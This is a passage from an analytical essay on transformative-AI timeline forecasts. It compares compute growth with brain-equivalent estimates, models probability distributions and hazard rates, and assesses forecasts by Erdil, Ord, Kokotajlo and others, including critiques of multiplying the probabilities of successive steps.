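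Growth in computing power has slowed a little. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If this continues, total computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's figure for NVIDIA chips alone, going back to 2019, is similar at 2.3-fold a year.

A more recent starting point makes up for some of the slowdown. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it equals one brain in Erdil's terms. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The dates below start from that total. The last column assumes that a billion people have remote jobs, which is probably too many,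 and that each works 2,000 hours a year. Because chips can run day and night, 230 million H100s could replace them.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | All human brains | All brains, if each needs 100 H100s | A billion remote workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | start of 2031 | late 2034 | start of 2028 |
| 2.5-fold (new sales since 2024) | mid-2032 | mid-2037 | August 2028 |
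| 2-fold | August 2034 | spring 2041 | mid-2029 |
| 1.5-fold | autumn 2040 | start of 2052 | start of 2032 |

For computing power to match all human brains only after 2035, its growth would have to average less than about 1.8-fold a year.

### How much does each assumption matter?

The brain figure is the least certain. Nobody can measure how many operations a computer needs to do what a brain does, and the true number could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Computing power has been growing so fast that a factor of a hundred moves the date by four or five years, which is a lot but less than one might expect.

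Erdil's figure can be checked indirectly against the price of computing. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had the equivalent of about a million H100s on average, so each cost a little under $2 an hour. If AI does an hour of a $100-an-hour engineer's work for 3% of the cost, that $3 pays for less than two hours of an H100, and perhaps less than one after the AI company takes its profit. One H100 therefore does roughly the work of one person on software tasks that AI can complete. Erdil's figure seems about right for programming, but his own argument implies that it is too low for messier work.

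The date also depends on whose work AI has to replace. Erdil starts by saying that AI will need as much computing power as "the humans who currently do these remote work tasks", but then compares it with every brain in the world, including those of children, farmers and people who are asleep. For remote work, the last column of the table fits his principle better, and it gives dates before 2030 if growth is at least 2-fold a year. Having enough chips by then doesn't mean AI will be able to do all remote work, only that a lack of chips wouldn't be what prevents it.

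Other corrections would make the dates later. Many AI chips are used for other things, such as choosing which posts people see on social media, and Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Developers also need chips for research and training. If only a tenth of all chips were available to replace workers, the dates would be two to two and a half years later at the two fastest rates in the table. Chips also rarely reach the speeds on their specification sheets.

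AI agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, so counting operations alone may not be the best way to measure capacity. Epoch AI took these factors into account and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by operations alone.

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Erdil's figures imply a rise of roughly 30% a year. If the faster rate lasted, his forecast would reach 10²⁶ about six years sooner. But most of the recent improvement came from a single generation of NVIDIA chips, and there was hardly any improvement before mid-2024.

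Even if computing power per dollar improves 49% a year, sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power until 2032 would require chip spending to rise almost 70% a year, from about $240 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $5 trillion, not including buildings and power. Epoch expects total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and thinks growth much faster than this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would increase computing power about 1.5-fold a year in the long run (the last row of the table).

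The estimate therefore depends more on Erdil's revenue argument than it appears to. Investors will spend $5 trillion a year only if AI earns enough to justify it, so anyone who expects revenue growth to slow sharply should expect growth in chips to do the same. Automating remote work alone is an exception, because on Erdil's brain figure, the 2.5-fold path to 230 million H100s would require chip spending of only about $700 billion a year by 2028.

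If total computing power grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would end the year equal to around 50 million H100s. By the end of 2028 it would be above 300 million at the recent pace, or nearer 120 million if it grew only as fast as chips improve. AI companies could also help by publishing how many hours of H100 time their systems use to complete a week of a real job. If it took about 40 hours, Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power would be right and the world would soon have enough chips for remote work. If it took 4,000, a billion remote workers would need about 23 billion H100s, and even at 2.5-fold growth a year there wouldn't be enough until late 2033.

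## Why a late median still leaves probability in the next ten years

Nobody has settled the disputes over revenue, AI research and the difficulty of whole jobs, and people who follow them closely still give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that this disagreement should make everyone less sure. Anyone who predicts a narrow range of years must think that well-informed people who predict dates outside it are very unlikely to understand the matter better. But when equally informed people disagree, Ord says, the other person understands it better about half the time. The dissenters also come from different fields, and nobody is in a position to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

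Most of these experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Ord looked at leading forecasts that Epoch AI had collected in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In a large survey of academic AI researchers, the combined 80% intervals were wider still, running from years to centuries. Patel, whose median for AI that learns office work as easily as a person does was 2032, reproduced a similarly wide curve by Benjamin Todd and said it roughly matched his own uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so the middle half of the probability spans 18 years.

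Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance to the next five years. A smooth curve through those figures gives a roughly 40% chance of it arriving before the end of 2035. In the July interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he repeated the median and said he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months. He thinks the best short answer to when it will arrive is "we don't know".

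Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast the same way. Its median was 2030, which most people would hear as "in three to five years", but it gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Ord imagines a policymaker finally understanding the forecast and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord thinks would be a pretty good summary. The figures are out of date because Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates several times.

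Kokotajlo's median was about four years away and his 10th percentile about one. Ord's median is about twelve years away and his 10th percentile about three. In both forecasts, the probability reaches 10% about a quarter of the way to the median. If another forecaster's curve starts the same way, it gives the next ten years more than a 10% chance as long as the median is less than 40 years away, and Erdil's was 20.

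### Half the probability comes before the median

A forecaster whose median is 20 years away assigns a 50% probability to the event happening within those 20 years. If that probability is spread evenly, the first decade gets 25%. For the first decade to get less than 10%, the second must get more than 40%, which is over four times as much. With a 30-year median, the second and third decades must together get more than 40%, so their average is more than twice the first decade's share.

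So a forecaster needs some reason to think that the near years are much less likely than the later ones. How much probability they get depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. The simplest assumption is that this never changes. Writing T for the wait, M for the median wait and t for the number of years that interest us, the chance of arrival by then is:

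P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

If the forecast event is equally likely in each year that it hasn't yet happened, its probability follows the formula for radioactive decay, with the median as the half-life. A 20-year median then means a chance of about 3.4% each year and 1 − 2^(−10/20), or 29%, over ten years. With a 30-year median, the ten-year probability is 21%. It drops below 10% only if the median is more than about 66 years away.

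The hazard rate can also rise or fall over time. Adding one number, k, to the formula covers both cases:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/M)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is 2, it starts at zero and rises in proportion to time. If k is ½, it falls, halving whenever the elapsed time quadruples.

Forecasters also often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. The wait is then as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. The formula is:

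P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/M) ÷ σ)

Here σ sets the width of the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Erdil's median of about 20 years and his 30% chance within ten determine σ. The natural logarithm of 10/20 is −0.693, and 30% of a standard bell curve lies below −0.524, so σ is 0.693 ÷ 0.524, or about 1.32. That gives an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 109 years. Erdil didn't publish an interval, and this one assumes his curve is lognormal.

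The table compares these shapes. In the last row, AI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, each with the same constant hazard.

| Shape of the forecast | Chance within ten years, 20-year median | Chance within ten years, 30-year median | Median at which the chance falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard (k = ½) | 39% | 33% | about 430 years |
| Lognormal with Erdil's spread | 30% | 20% | 54 years |
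| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 29% | 21% | 66 years |
| Rising hazard (k = 2) | 16% | 7% | 26 years |
| Three breakthroughs in a row | 15% | 6% | 24 years |

Every shape in the table gives more than a 10% chance within ten years if the median is 20 years away, but only some do if it is 30 years away. Each chance is one to three percentage points lower for the period from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, which is nine years instead of ten.

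### What each shape says about the world

A constant hazard suits someone who thinks advanced AI depends on one unpredictable discovery, and that no current evidence shows how close it is. The discovery is then as likely next year as in any later year, provided it hasn't been made before that year begins.

In the interview, Ord gave some reasons why the hazard could fall even as AI keeps improving. Computing power for AI grew so quickly partly because companies spent more and turned existing chip production over to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. Human writing to train on is also running short, since each new year of books and scientific papers adds little to the existing stock. He thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, building it may require ideas nobody has yet. In that case, it is more likely to arrive in any one of the next several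 years than in a later year, and the wait after them could be very long. Someone who believes this can have a very late median and still think the next ten years are quite dangerous.

With a rising hazard and a 30-year median, the chance that AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already arrived, is less than 0.1% in the first year, about 1.5% in the tenth and 4.4% in the thirtieth. This fits the view that AI lacks too much to arrive soon, but that each year of research and chipmaking brings it closer. The chance follows a similar pattern if AI needs several breakthroughs in a row, because all of them would have to come quickly for AI to arrive early. Besiroglu's list of three missing abilities is an example only if the abilities have to come one after another.

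The most direct way to get the ten-year chance below 10% is to know of something that AI requires and that can't be ready for years. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the milestone is impossible before some date and gives it a constant hazard afterwards. To get below 10%, the forecaster has to rule out slightly more than the first eight years if the median is 20 years away, or about the first six and a half if it is 30 years away.

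Few known obstacles are that firm. A shortage of chips is the obvious candidate, but at recent rates of growth, the world would by the early 2030s have as much computing power as Erdil thinks is necessary.

Ord suggests that experience is a better candidate. He compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who is still applying for entry-level jobs. Running Apple or becoming a partner in a law firm takes knowledge of a particular culture, other people's trust, and experience of crises and business cycles. Copies of an AI could pool what they learn, and simulations might help, but even many copies can't gain experience from events that haven't happened yet. Ord guesses that the need for experience could add anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

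If he's right, this is a decent reason to doubt that AI will do every remote job by 2035. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will be dangerous by then, because a system might be able to take over the world, or greatly speed up research, without being able to run a company like Apple.

A forecaster can also put less than 10% on the next ten years by giving an unusually narrow range. In a lognormal distribution, the 10th percentile multiplied by the 90th equals the square of the median. For the 10th percentile to be more than ten years away, a forecaster with a 30-year median needs a 90th percentile under 90 years. With Erdil's 20-year median, the 90th percentile has to be under 40 years, which means an 80% interval of about 10 to 40 years, narrower than any in Epoch AI's 2023 collection. People can reasonably be that precise about a railway line, because engineers know what has to be built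 and roughly how long each part takes, but nobody has a plan of that kind for AI.

### Mixing models

Each of these calculations uses a single curve, but most people aren't sure which model of AI progress is right. They should work out the probability under each model and average the results, weighted by how likely they think each model is to be right. If a forecaster gives a fast model weight w, and the probability of arrival by 2035 under that model is p, the overall probability is at least w × p, whatever the other models imply.

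If a forecaster has 20% credence in a fast model that gives an 80% chance by 2035, that model contributes 16 percentage points to the forecast. If the slower models average 5%, they add 4 points, for a total of 20%. To stay below 10%, the forecaster's credence in the fast model must be under 12.5% if the others give zero, and under about 7% if they average 5%. Credence that low requires a lot of confidence that a view held by many well-informed people is wrong.

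An example from the interview shows how someone can have a late median and still assign probability to the next ten years. Ord points out that AI keeps going from weak scores on a test to nearly perfect ones, but nobody knows how many layers of ability lie beyond the current tests, perhaps one or perhaps ten. Suppose each layer takes six years on average, with a constant hazard, and starts only when the previous one is complete. If one layer is left, the chance of finishing within ten years is 81%. If ten are left, it is practically zero. Someone who puts 20% on one layer and 80% on ten has a median more than 50 years away, but still gives the next ten years a 16% chance.

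The same method works for experts. Ord writes that one "could do a lot worse" than to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for the automation of remote jobs. As a rough approximation, give each of them a constant hazard:

| | Median wait in 2023 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 82% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 41% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 16% |
| Average of the three | | 47% |

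Dropping Kokotajlo lowers the average to 29%. Getting it below 10% while keeping all three would take at least eleven more equally credible experts who put the probability at zero. Such experts may exist, since many economists and scientists outside AI expect a very long wait. But "more than a century away" is usually a median too, and hardly anyone who gives one would say the probability for the next ten years is exactly zero.

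### Two years without arrival

When a forecast is wide, each year that passes without the predicted event does little to reduce the chance of an early date. Suppose it is April 2027, two years after Erdil published his essay, and AI still can't do all remote work. His fitted curve put the chance that AI would reach that point in those two years at only 4%, so the chance of arrival by the original ten-year deadline, now eight years away, falls only from 30% to 27%. The chance for the ten years starting in 2027 is 32%, up from 30% for the ten years starting in 2025, and the median moves from April 2045 to about autumn 2046.

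A quiet period is much stronger evidence against a bold forecast. Suppose the fast model, again with 20% credence, gave a 50% chance of arrival within the first two years. If nothing arrives in that time, a forecaster should cut the model's weight to 11%. The model's chance of arrival also falls, from 80% over the full ten years to 60% over the remaining eight, because arrival in the first two years has been ruled out. Its contribution to the forecast drops from 16 points to about 7.

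If 2028 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and no deliberate slowdown explains the delay, anyone who based their near-term probability mostly on the November 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues should reduce it a good deal. Someone whose probability is spread over as wide a range of dates as Ord's should reduce it less.

These calculations also assume that we learn nothing in the meantime except whether AI has arrived. New revenue figures and test results could move the forecast much more. A reader of the December 2025 model asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain. AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that evidence of slower progress might make the forecasters less certain. Computing power and research staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, so a delay spreads the remaining probability over a longer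 period.

This matters for the 10% question because disappointing news can make the median much later while lowering the near-term probability less than one would expect. If Erdil's median moved from 20 years to 30 with the same spread, his ten-year chance would fall from 30% to 20%. If the spread (σ) also grew from 1.32 to 1.6, it would fall only to 25%.

### Is the width just ignorance?

A sceptic could reasonably object that a wide forecast reflects how little its author knows, which is no evidence that the event will happen soon. The objection has force because two forecasters could both claim not to know the date and still give the next ten years very different probabilities. Spreading probability evenly over the next thousand years gives the next ten years 1%, while giving equal shares to waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years gives them 33%.

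Choosing between them requires evidence, such as how quickly AI's abilities, revenue and computing power have grown. But a forecaster with a median of 20 or 30 years has already used that evidence. The person who spread the probability evenly over a thousand years has a median of 500. The objection is therefore much less effective against the figures in this section, which all start from a median that a forecaster had reasons for choosing, than against near-term probabilities derived from pure ignorance.

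Ord worries that politicians will make the opposite mistake and treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor whose town lies near a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year and others say ten years or more, and the mayor chooses ten. The sensible response is to prepare for both, with an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early and earthworks to divert the lava if there is time to build them.

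### Do the experts make the same mistakes?

Averaging experts' forecasts works best when their errors are unrelated, and AI forecasters' errors probably aren't. They read and argue with one another, and they rely on the same few charts from METR and Epoch AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave only an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After a single METR report in November, all of the group's forecasters favoured 2027. Their agreement should therefore count for much less than if they had reached that date independently.

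Deference makes this worse. If every expert shifts towards the average out of modesty, the forecasts converge without anyone learning anything, and later readers will mistake the convergence for agreement. Forecasters could help by publishing their estimates from both before and after they considered other people's views.

Forecasters' shared errors can also go in either direction. The AI Futures forecasters might all be trusting the same misleading trend, while the Forecasting Research Institute's large panel has been too pessimistic about AI performance on several tests. Someone who suspects a shared error but doesn't know its direction should use a wider range than the experts' disagreement suggests, rather than become confident in a late date.

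Ord's argument also depends on who counts as a peer. In December 2025, AI Futures Project saw the same disagreement and concluded that it had to make its own forecast, because most experts didn't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. This is a reasonable complaint about survey respondents, but it didn't lead to a narrow forecast, since Lifland's own 80% interval for the Automated Coder was still more than fifty years wide.

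### What exactly would have arrived?

Some of the spread in timeline forecasts comes from how the questions are framed. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, answers differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the chance of arrival by a given year or the year at which the chance would reach a given level. Both questions concern the same probability curve, so a respondent with a settled view should give matching answers. The survey's wide spread therefore reflects confusion as well as considered doubt. The full curves that forecasters such as Ord and Kokotajlo have published for a stated milestone are better evidence that informed people are unsure.

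Ord defines his milestone loosely, though. He introduces transformative AI with three examples joined by "or": the ability to take over, mass unemployability and doubled progress. In his forecast, he joins the ability to take over and doubled progress with "and". This difference could change the probability a lot. If two events each have a 40% chance by 2035 and are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 64% and the chance of both is 16%. Ord's milestones are surely related, which brings the two figures closer together.

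On the forum LessWrong, commenters on Forethought's essay disagreed about how closely the three examples are related. One thought they needed separate forecasts, and that AI might become able to take over years after the other two had happened. Another replied that if AI had made half of humanity unemployable and doubled the rate of progress, huge numbers of AI systems would already be doing AI research, perhaps a hundred times as fast as people. Ten years of ideas would then take about five weeks, and an AI able to take over would soon follow. A third expected those systems to use up the easier ideas quickly and then have to wait for better chips, which is close to Erdil's view of AI research. The first commenter ended up less sure, but still thought it plausible that AI could do most paid work for several years without matching people at everything.

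A government deciding whether to prepare would do best to estimate the probability of each event separately. It could reasonably put the chance that every remote job is automated by 2035 below 10% and still put the chance of dangerous AI by then above 10%.

### A long right tail doesn't make early dates likelier

The last objection is that a range as wide as Ord's, which extends beyond 100 years, need not include much probability in the near future. If Ord moved his 90th percentile from 100 years to 1,000 and changed nothing else, he would still give the next five years a 1 in 5 chance. Half of the probability lies before the median however long the rest takes, so the probability in the next ten years depends only on how the forecaster spreads that first half.

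A lognormal distribution obscures this because one number, σ, controls both sides. Anyone who raises σ to allow for a very long wait also raises the chance of a very short one. This problem affects the 20% for a 30-year median, which uses Erdil's spread, but not the 30% for Erdil, which he stated himself and the curve was fitted to match. A forecaster with a 30-year median could reasonably go below 10% for the next ten years if they had good reason to think AI more than twice as likely to arrive in each of the two decades after that.

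## What the longer forecasts say about 2035

Almost every forecaster discussed so far, including those with the latest dates, gives their own milestone at least a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Few of them have stated a probability for that deadline, so most of the probabilities below are estimates based on the dates they published.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of 2035 | Where the figure comes from |
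|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 | about 32% | Stated as 30% by April 2035, then extended |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2040 or 2041 | about 38% | Derived from the median |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | about 40% | Derived from his percentiles |
| Lifland | January 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2032 | about 60% | Derived from his percentiles |
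| Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI | January 2035 | just over 50% | Derived from the median |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | about 73% | Ord's reading of a chart |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | well over 50% | Minimum implied by the median |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | before 2030 | at least 80% | Stated for January 2035 |
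| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | after 2032 | at least 45% | Stated for the start of 2033 |
| Greenblatt | early 2026 | TED-AI | 2034 | over 50% | Minimum implied by the median |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 2050, if it happens | 10% to 14% | Derived from the 25th percentile |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 2047, if it happens | 13% to 16% | Derived from the median |
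| Metaculus | October 2025 | General AI, including robotics | June 2033 | 55% to 58% | Derived from the median and 75th percentile |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | about 72% | Derived from the median and 75th percentile |

### How to work out the missing figures

Erdil's 30% covers the ten years to April 2035. On the lognormal curve that fits his forecast, the remaining eight months of 2035 add about two percentage points. Besiroglu gave only a median, so the 38% is calculated as if his forecast were as spread out as Erdil's. If Besiroglu instead thinks the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs steadily, his figure is between 26% and 30%.

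Ord's essay for Forethought gives Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term. The probabilities add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. If the increase is spread evenly over those four years, the total by the end of 2035 is about 73%.

Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder has a long tail beyond its median, with only about ten percentage points of probability between mid-2032 and the end of 2035. In both Metaculus forecasts, the end of 2035 falls between the published median and 75th percentile.

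Forecasts made when expectations of rapid AI progress were lowest in 2025 don't change the outlook for 2035 much. Greenblatt had just moved his dates later when he published his August 2025 forecast with Redwood Research, and he still gave a 45% probability by a date three years before the 2035 deadline.

Derived figures like Besiroglu's could be wrong if people with late medians think quite differently about the near future. Lifland's earlier forecast is a check on this because it included both a late median and a near-term probability. According to the AI Futures Project, his median in July 2022 was about 2050, and he gave roughly 20% by 2036. A constant hazard would have implied nearly 30%, so he evidently thought the early years less likely than the later ones, but his figure was still above 10%.

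### The panel closest to 10%

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that its panel will agree this century that AGI exists, which leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. The experts' overall probability for 2035 is 80% of the figure based on that assumption, so it is below 10% only if that figure is below 12.5%.

The institute's summary gives no figure for 2035. The lowest percentile it reports is the 25th, which is 2039 for the experts and works out to a 20% chance overall by the end of that year. The survey closed in May 2026, so 2036 to 2039 makes up less than a third of the time from then to the end of 2039. The chance by the end of 2035 would be below 10% only if more than half of that 20% fell in those last four years. Each of them would then have about two and a half times the probability of each earlier year.

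If the experts spread their 25% evenly across the years, the conditional figure for 2035 is about 18% and the total is 14%. If they think the yearly chance climbs steadily from zero, the conditional figure is almost exactly 12.5% and the total is 10%. Some experts must be well below that, since these figures are based on the median panellist's answers.

The summary gives only a median for the superforecasters, which is 2047. If their answers are distributed like the experts', their 25th percentile would be in 2038 and their cumulative probability for 2035 would be 13% to 16%.

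These totals also allow for the time the panel would need to agree. If that took two years, AGI that existed by the end of 2035 would count by the end of 2037. The experts' total for the end of 2037 is 15% to 17%.

The same survey's question about AI's importance by 2040 is closer to a question about transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then, and the superforecasters gave about 32%. The experts' total combines 24% for level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11% for level 10, the level of the rise of humans. The superforecasters gave those levels 23% and 8.5%.

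If the yearly chance climbs steadily from zero, these figures imply 15% and 14% by the end of 2035. The experts' forecast for that date would be below 10% only if more than 70% of the probability fell between 2036 and 2040. These are averages, which a few very bullish panellists can pull upwards, so they aren't directly comparable with the median answers about AGI. But they suggest that many panellists expect enormous effects from AI that doesn't meet the institute's strict definition of AGI.

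### What an Automated Coder implies

Halstead's 80% is the highest stated figure in the table but the weakest guide to transformative AI, because an Automated Coder only has to be good at programming. If transformative AI has to come after the Automated Coder, its probability can't be higher than the Automated Coder's, but it could be far lower. Someone who agreed with Halstead about coding, but gave transformative AI less than a 12.5% chance of following in time, would put its overall probability below 10%.

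Halstead doesn't believe that himself. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, he describes capping the model's estimate of the wait between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He chose the cap for each simulation at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, so TED-AI follows within five years in at least half of the simulations. He also gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Together these imply at least a 30% chance (half of 60%) of TED-AI by January 2035.

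The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The chance of a slowdown long enough to push TED-AI past 2035 would have to be more than two in three to bring Halstead's 30% below 10%, and more than four in five to do the same for a forecaster who gives TED-AI 50%. Such a slowdown is possible, but a government that postponed its own preparations because it expected one would be relying on other people to act.

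### Working through Erdil's 30%

Fully automating remote work is a much more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, but it isn't the same as transformative AI. Remote workers are a minority of the world's workforce, so AI could replace all of them without making half of humanity unemployable. Research would speed up because so much of it is desk work, but new drugs would still need trials and new chips would still need factories.

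Suppose AI can transform the world only after it has automated remote work. If there is a 30% chance of that automation by 2035, then a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2035 means that it arrives by then in a third of the cases where remote work has been automated.

Timing alone probably doesn't prevent that. On Erdil's fitted curve, the chance of automation reaches 10% near the end of 2028. If transformation always followed automation after a fixed delay, the delay would have to be about seven years for the chance of transformation by 2035 to be 10%. If the yearly chance of automation instead climbs steadily from zero, a delay of nearly five years would be enough.

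Erdil expects explosive growth once AI has automated much of the economy, so he would presumably put the conditional probability well above one in three, but others would not. Experts who were asked to imagine AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks forecast American growth of only about 4% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Someone who agrees with them could accept Erdil's 30% and still put the probability of a civilisational effect below 10%, at least if they measure the effect by growth. But Ord's definition also covers AI that could take over from humanity, and slow growth is weaker evidence against that.

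Transformative AI could also come before remote work is fully automated. Erdil himself gives about a 10% chance to a software-only singularity within the decade. It might fizzle out before changing much, but if it did transform the world, this scenario alone would bring the probability of transformative AI close to 10%.

Assume that a software-only singularity would soon lead to the automation of remote work, so Erdil's 10% is part of his 30%. The other 20 points are futures in which remote work is automated by 2035 without one. The table shows what share of these would have to be transformative by 2035 for the total to reach 10%:

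| Software-only singularities that transform the world by 2035 | Share needed among the other automated futures |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 25% |
| 70% | 15% |
| All | 0% |

The shares in the second column would be smaller if some software-only singularities happened without remote work being fully automated by 2035. To get below 10% from Erdil's figures, someone would have to think both that a tenfold acceleration in AI research would often have little effect and that replacing all the world's office workers would usually not transform the world within a few years.

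Forecasters could make this less speculative by publishing the conditional probabilities. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, and how likely transformative effects were after that. Answers to the same two questions about remote work would be more useful to a government than another median forecast.

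### Under 1% by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the boldest low forecast, a 0.4% chance. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a background in chip physics. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the probability between 10% and 45%.

They listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied those chances together. The last column changes three of their estimates. It gives 90% to each of the two steps that depend on cheap, plentiful computing, on the assumption that this will be available, and omits the step about robots because remote work doesn't need them.

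| Step | Their estimate | Remote work only, with cheap and plentiful computing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% | 90% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | not needed |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 90% |
| Regulation doesn't cause a long delay | 70% | 70% |
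| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 90% |
| A depression doesn't | 95% | 95% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **7%** |

The cost estimate lowers Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast more than any other step. They thought a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. At $2 an hour for an H100, enough computing to match one brain costs $2 an hour on Erdil's figure and at least $200,000 an hour on theirs. They were very unsure of their estimate, and allowed for AI needing 10,000 times more or less computing. But AI has since done METR's software tasks for about 3% of what people cost, so the 16% chance they gave this step seems too low, at least for clean technical work.

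Even with both hardware steps at 90%, the total chance by 2043 is only 7%. Ignoring regulation and delays caused by AI, as the AI Futures forecasters do, raises it to 12%. The remaining obstacle is the first two steps, which have a combined chance of 24%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that many human skills take years to learn because the learner has to act, wait for the result and try again. Ord has a similar worry about experience, which AI companies haven't resolved. Someone who accepts the 24% has a decent reason to put the chance for remote work by 2035 below 10%.

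The 0.4% is a poor guide to transformative AI in Ord's sense because the contest's definition was so strict. AI had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost, and the paper took this to mean large-scale deployment. Driverless vehicles that replaced every human driver wouldn't have been enough, and neither would a superhuman AI that was too expensive to replace workers, even though such an AI might need to act only once to cause a catastrophe. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders wrote that AGI of some kind by 2043 was "much, much" likelier than the transformative kind. He guessed a 3% chance of the transformative kind by 2053, and the paper estimated 41% by 2100.

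### What goes wrong when people multiply steps

Ten steps must average about 79% each to give a combined probability of 10%. Many people feel immodest giving 95% to anything uncertain, so they say 60% or 70%, which makes the combined probability very low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their main complaint is that when people estimate the later steps, they don't properly imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Consider five steps that each have a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. But suppose they all depend on whether AI takes over AI research, which has a 30% chance. If it does, each step has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 33% chance. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is now 18%.

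Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made roughly this objection to the paper. He thought automating research and development would radically shorten the wait for everything else, and should be among the most important considerations in any such forecast. The paper allows for some of this. Its 46% for chip and power production assumes that companies build factories far faster than they do today, and the authors said their unconditional figure would be much lower. But they doubted that AI would rapidly improve hardware, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. They and Christiano disagree mainly about how much automated researchers could achieve, which nobody has settled.

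A reader found a different problem in the last five steps, which together imply a 62% chance that something derails progress. The five technical steps have about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so if they are, they will probably have been finished shortly before then. Any earlier war or depression would not have prevented them, and there would be little time left for a new one. The chance of derailment should therefore be much lower than 62%.

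Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument can mislead even careful forecasters. In 2023, a group of superforecasters assessed a six-step argument that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their median answers for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the difference arises because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products. People also often make the opposite mistake and overestimate the total, because they find a detailed story convincing and forget that every part has to come true. Listing the steps still helps show where two people disagree, as long as they also estimate the total directly and ask why it differs from the product.

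### The superforecasters of 2022

A larger group reached figures below 10% without multiplying probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They finished on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

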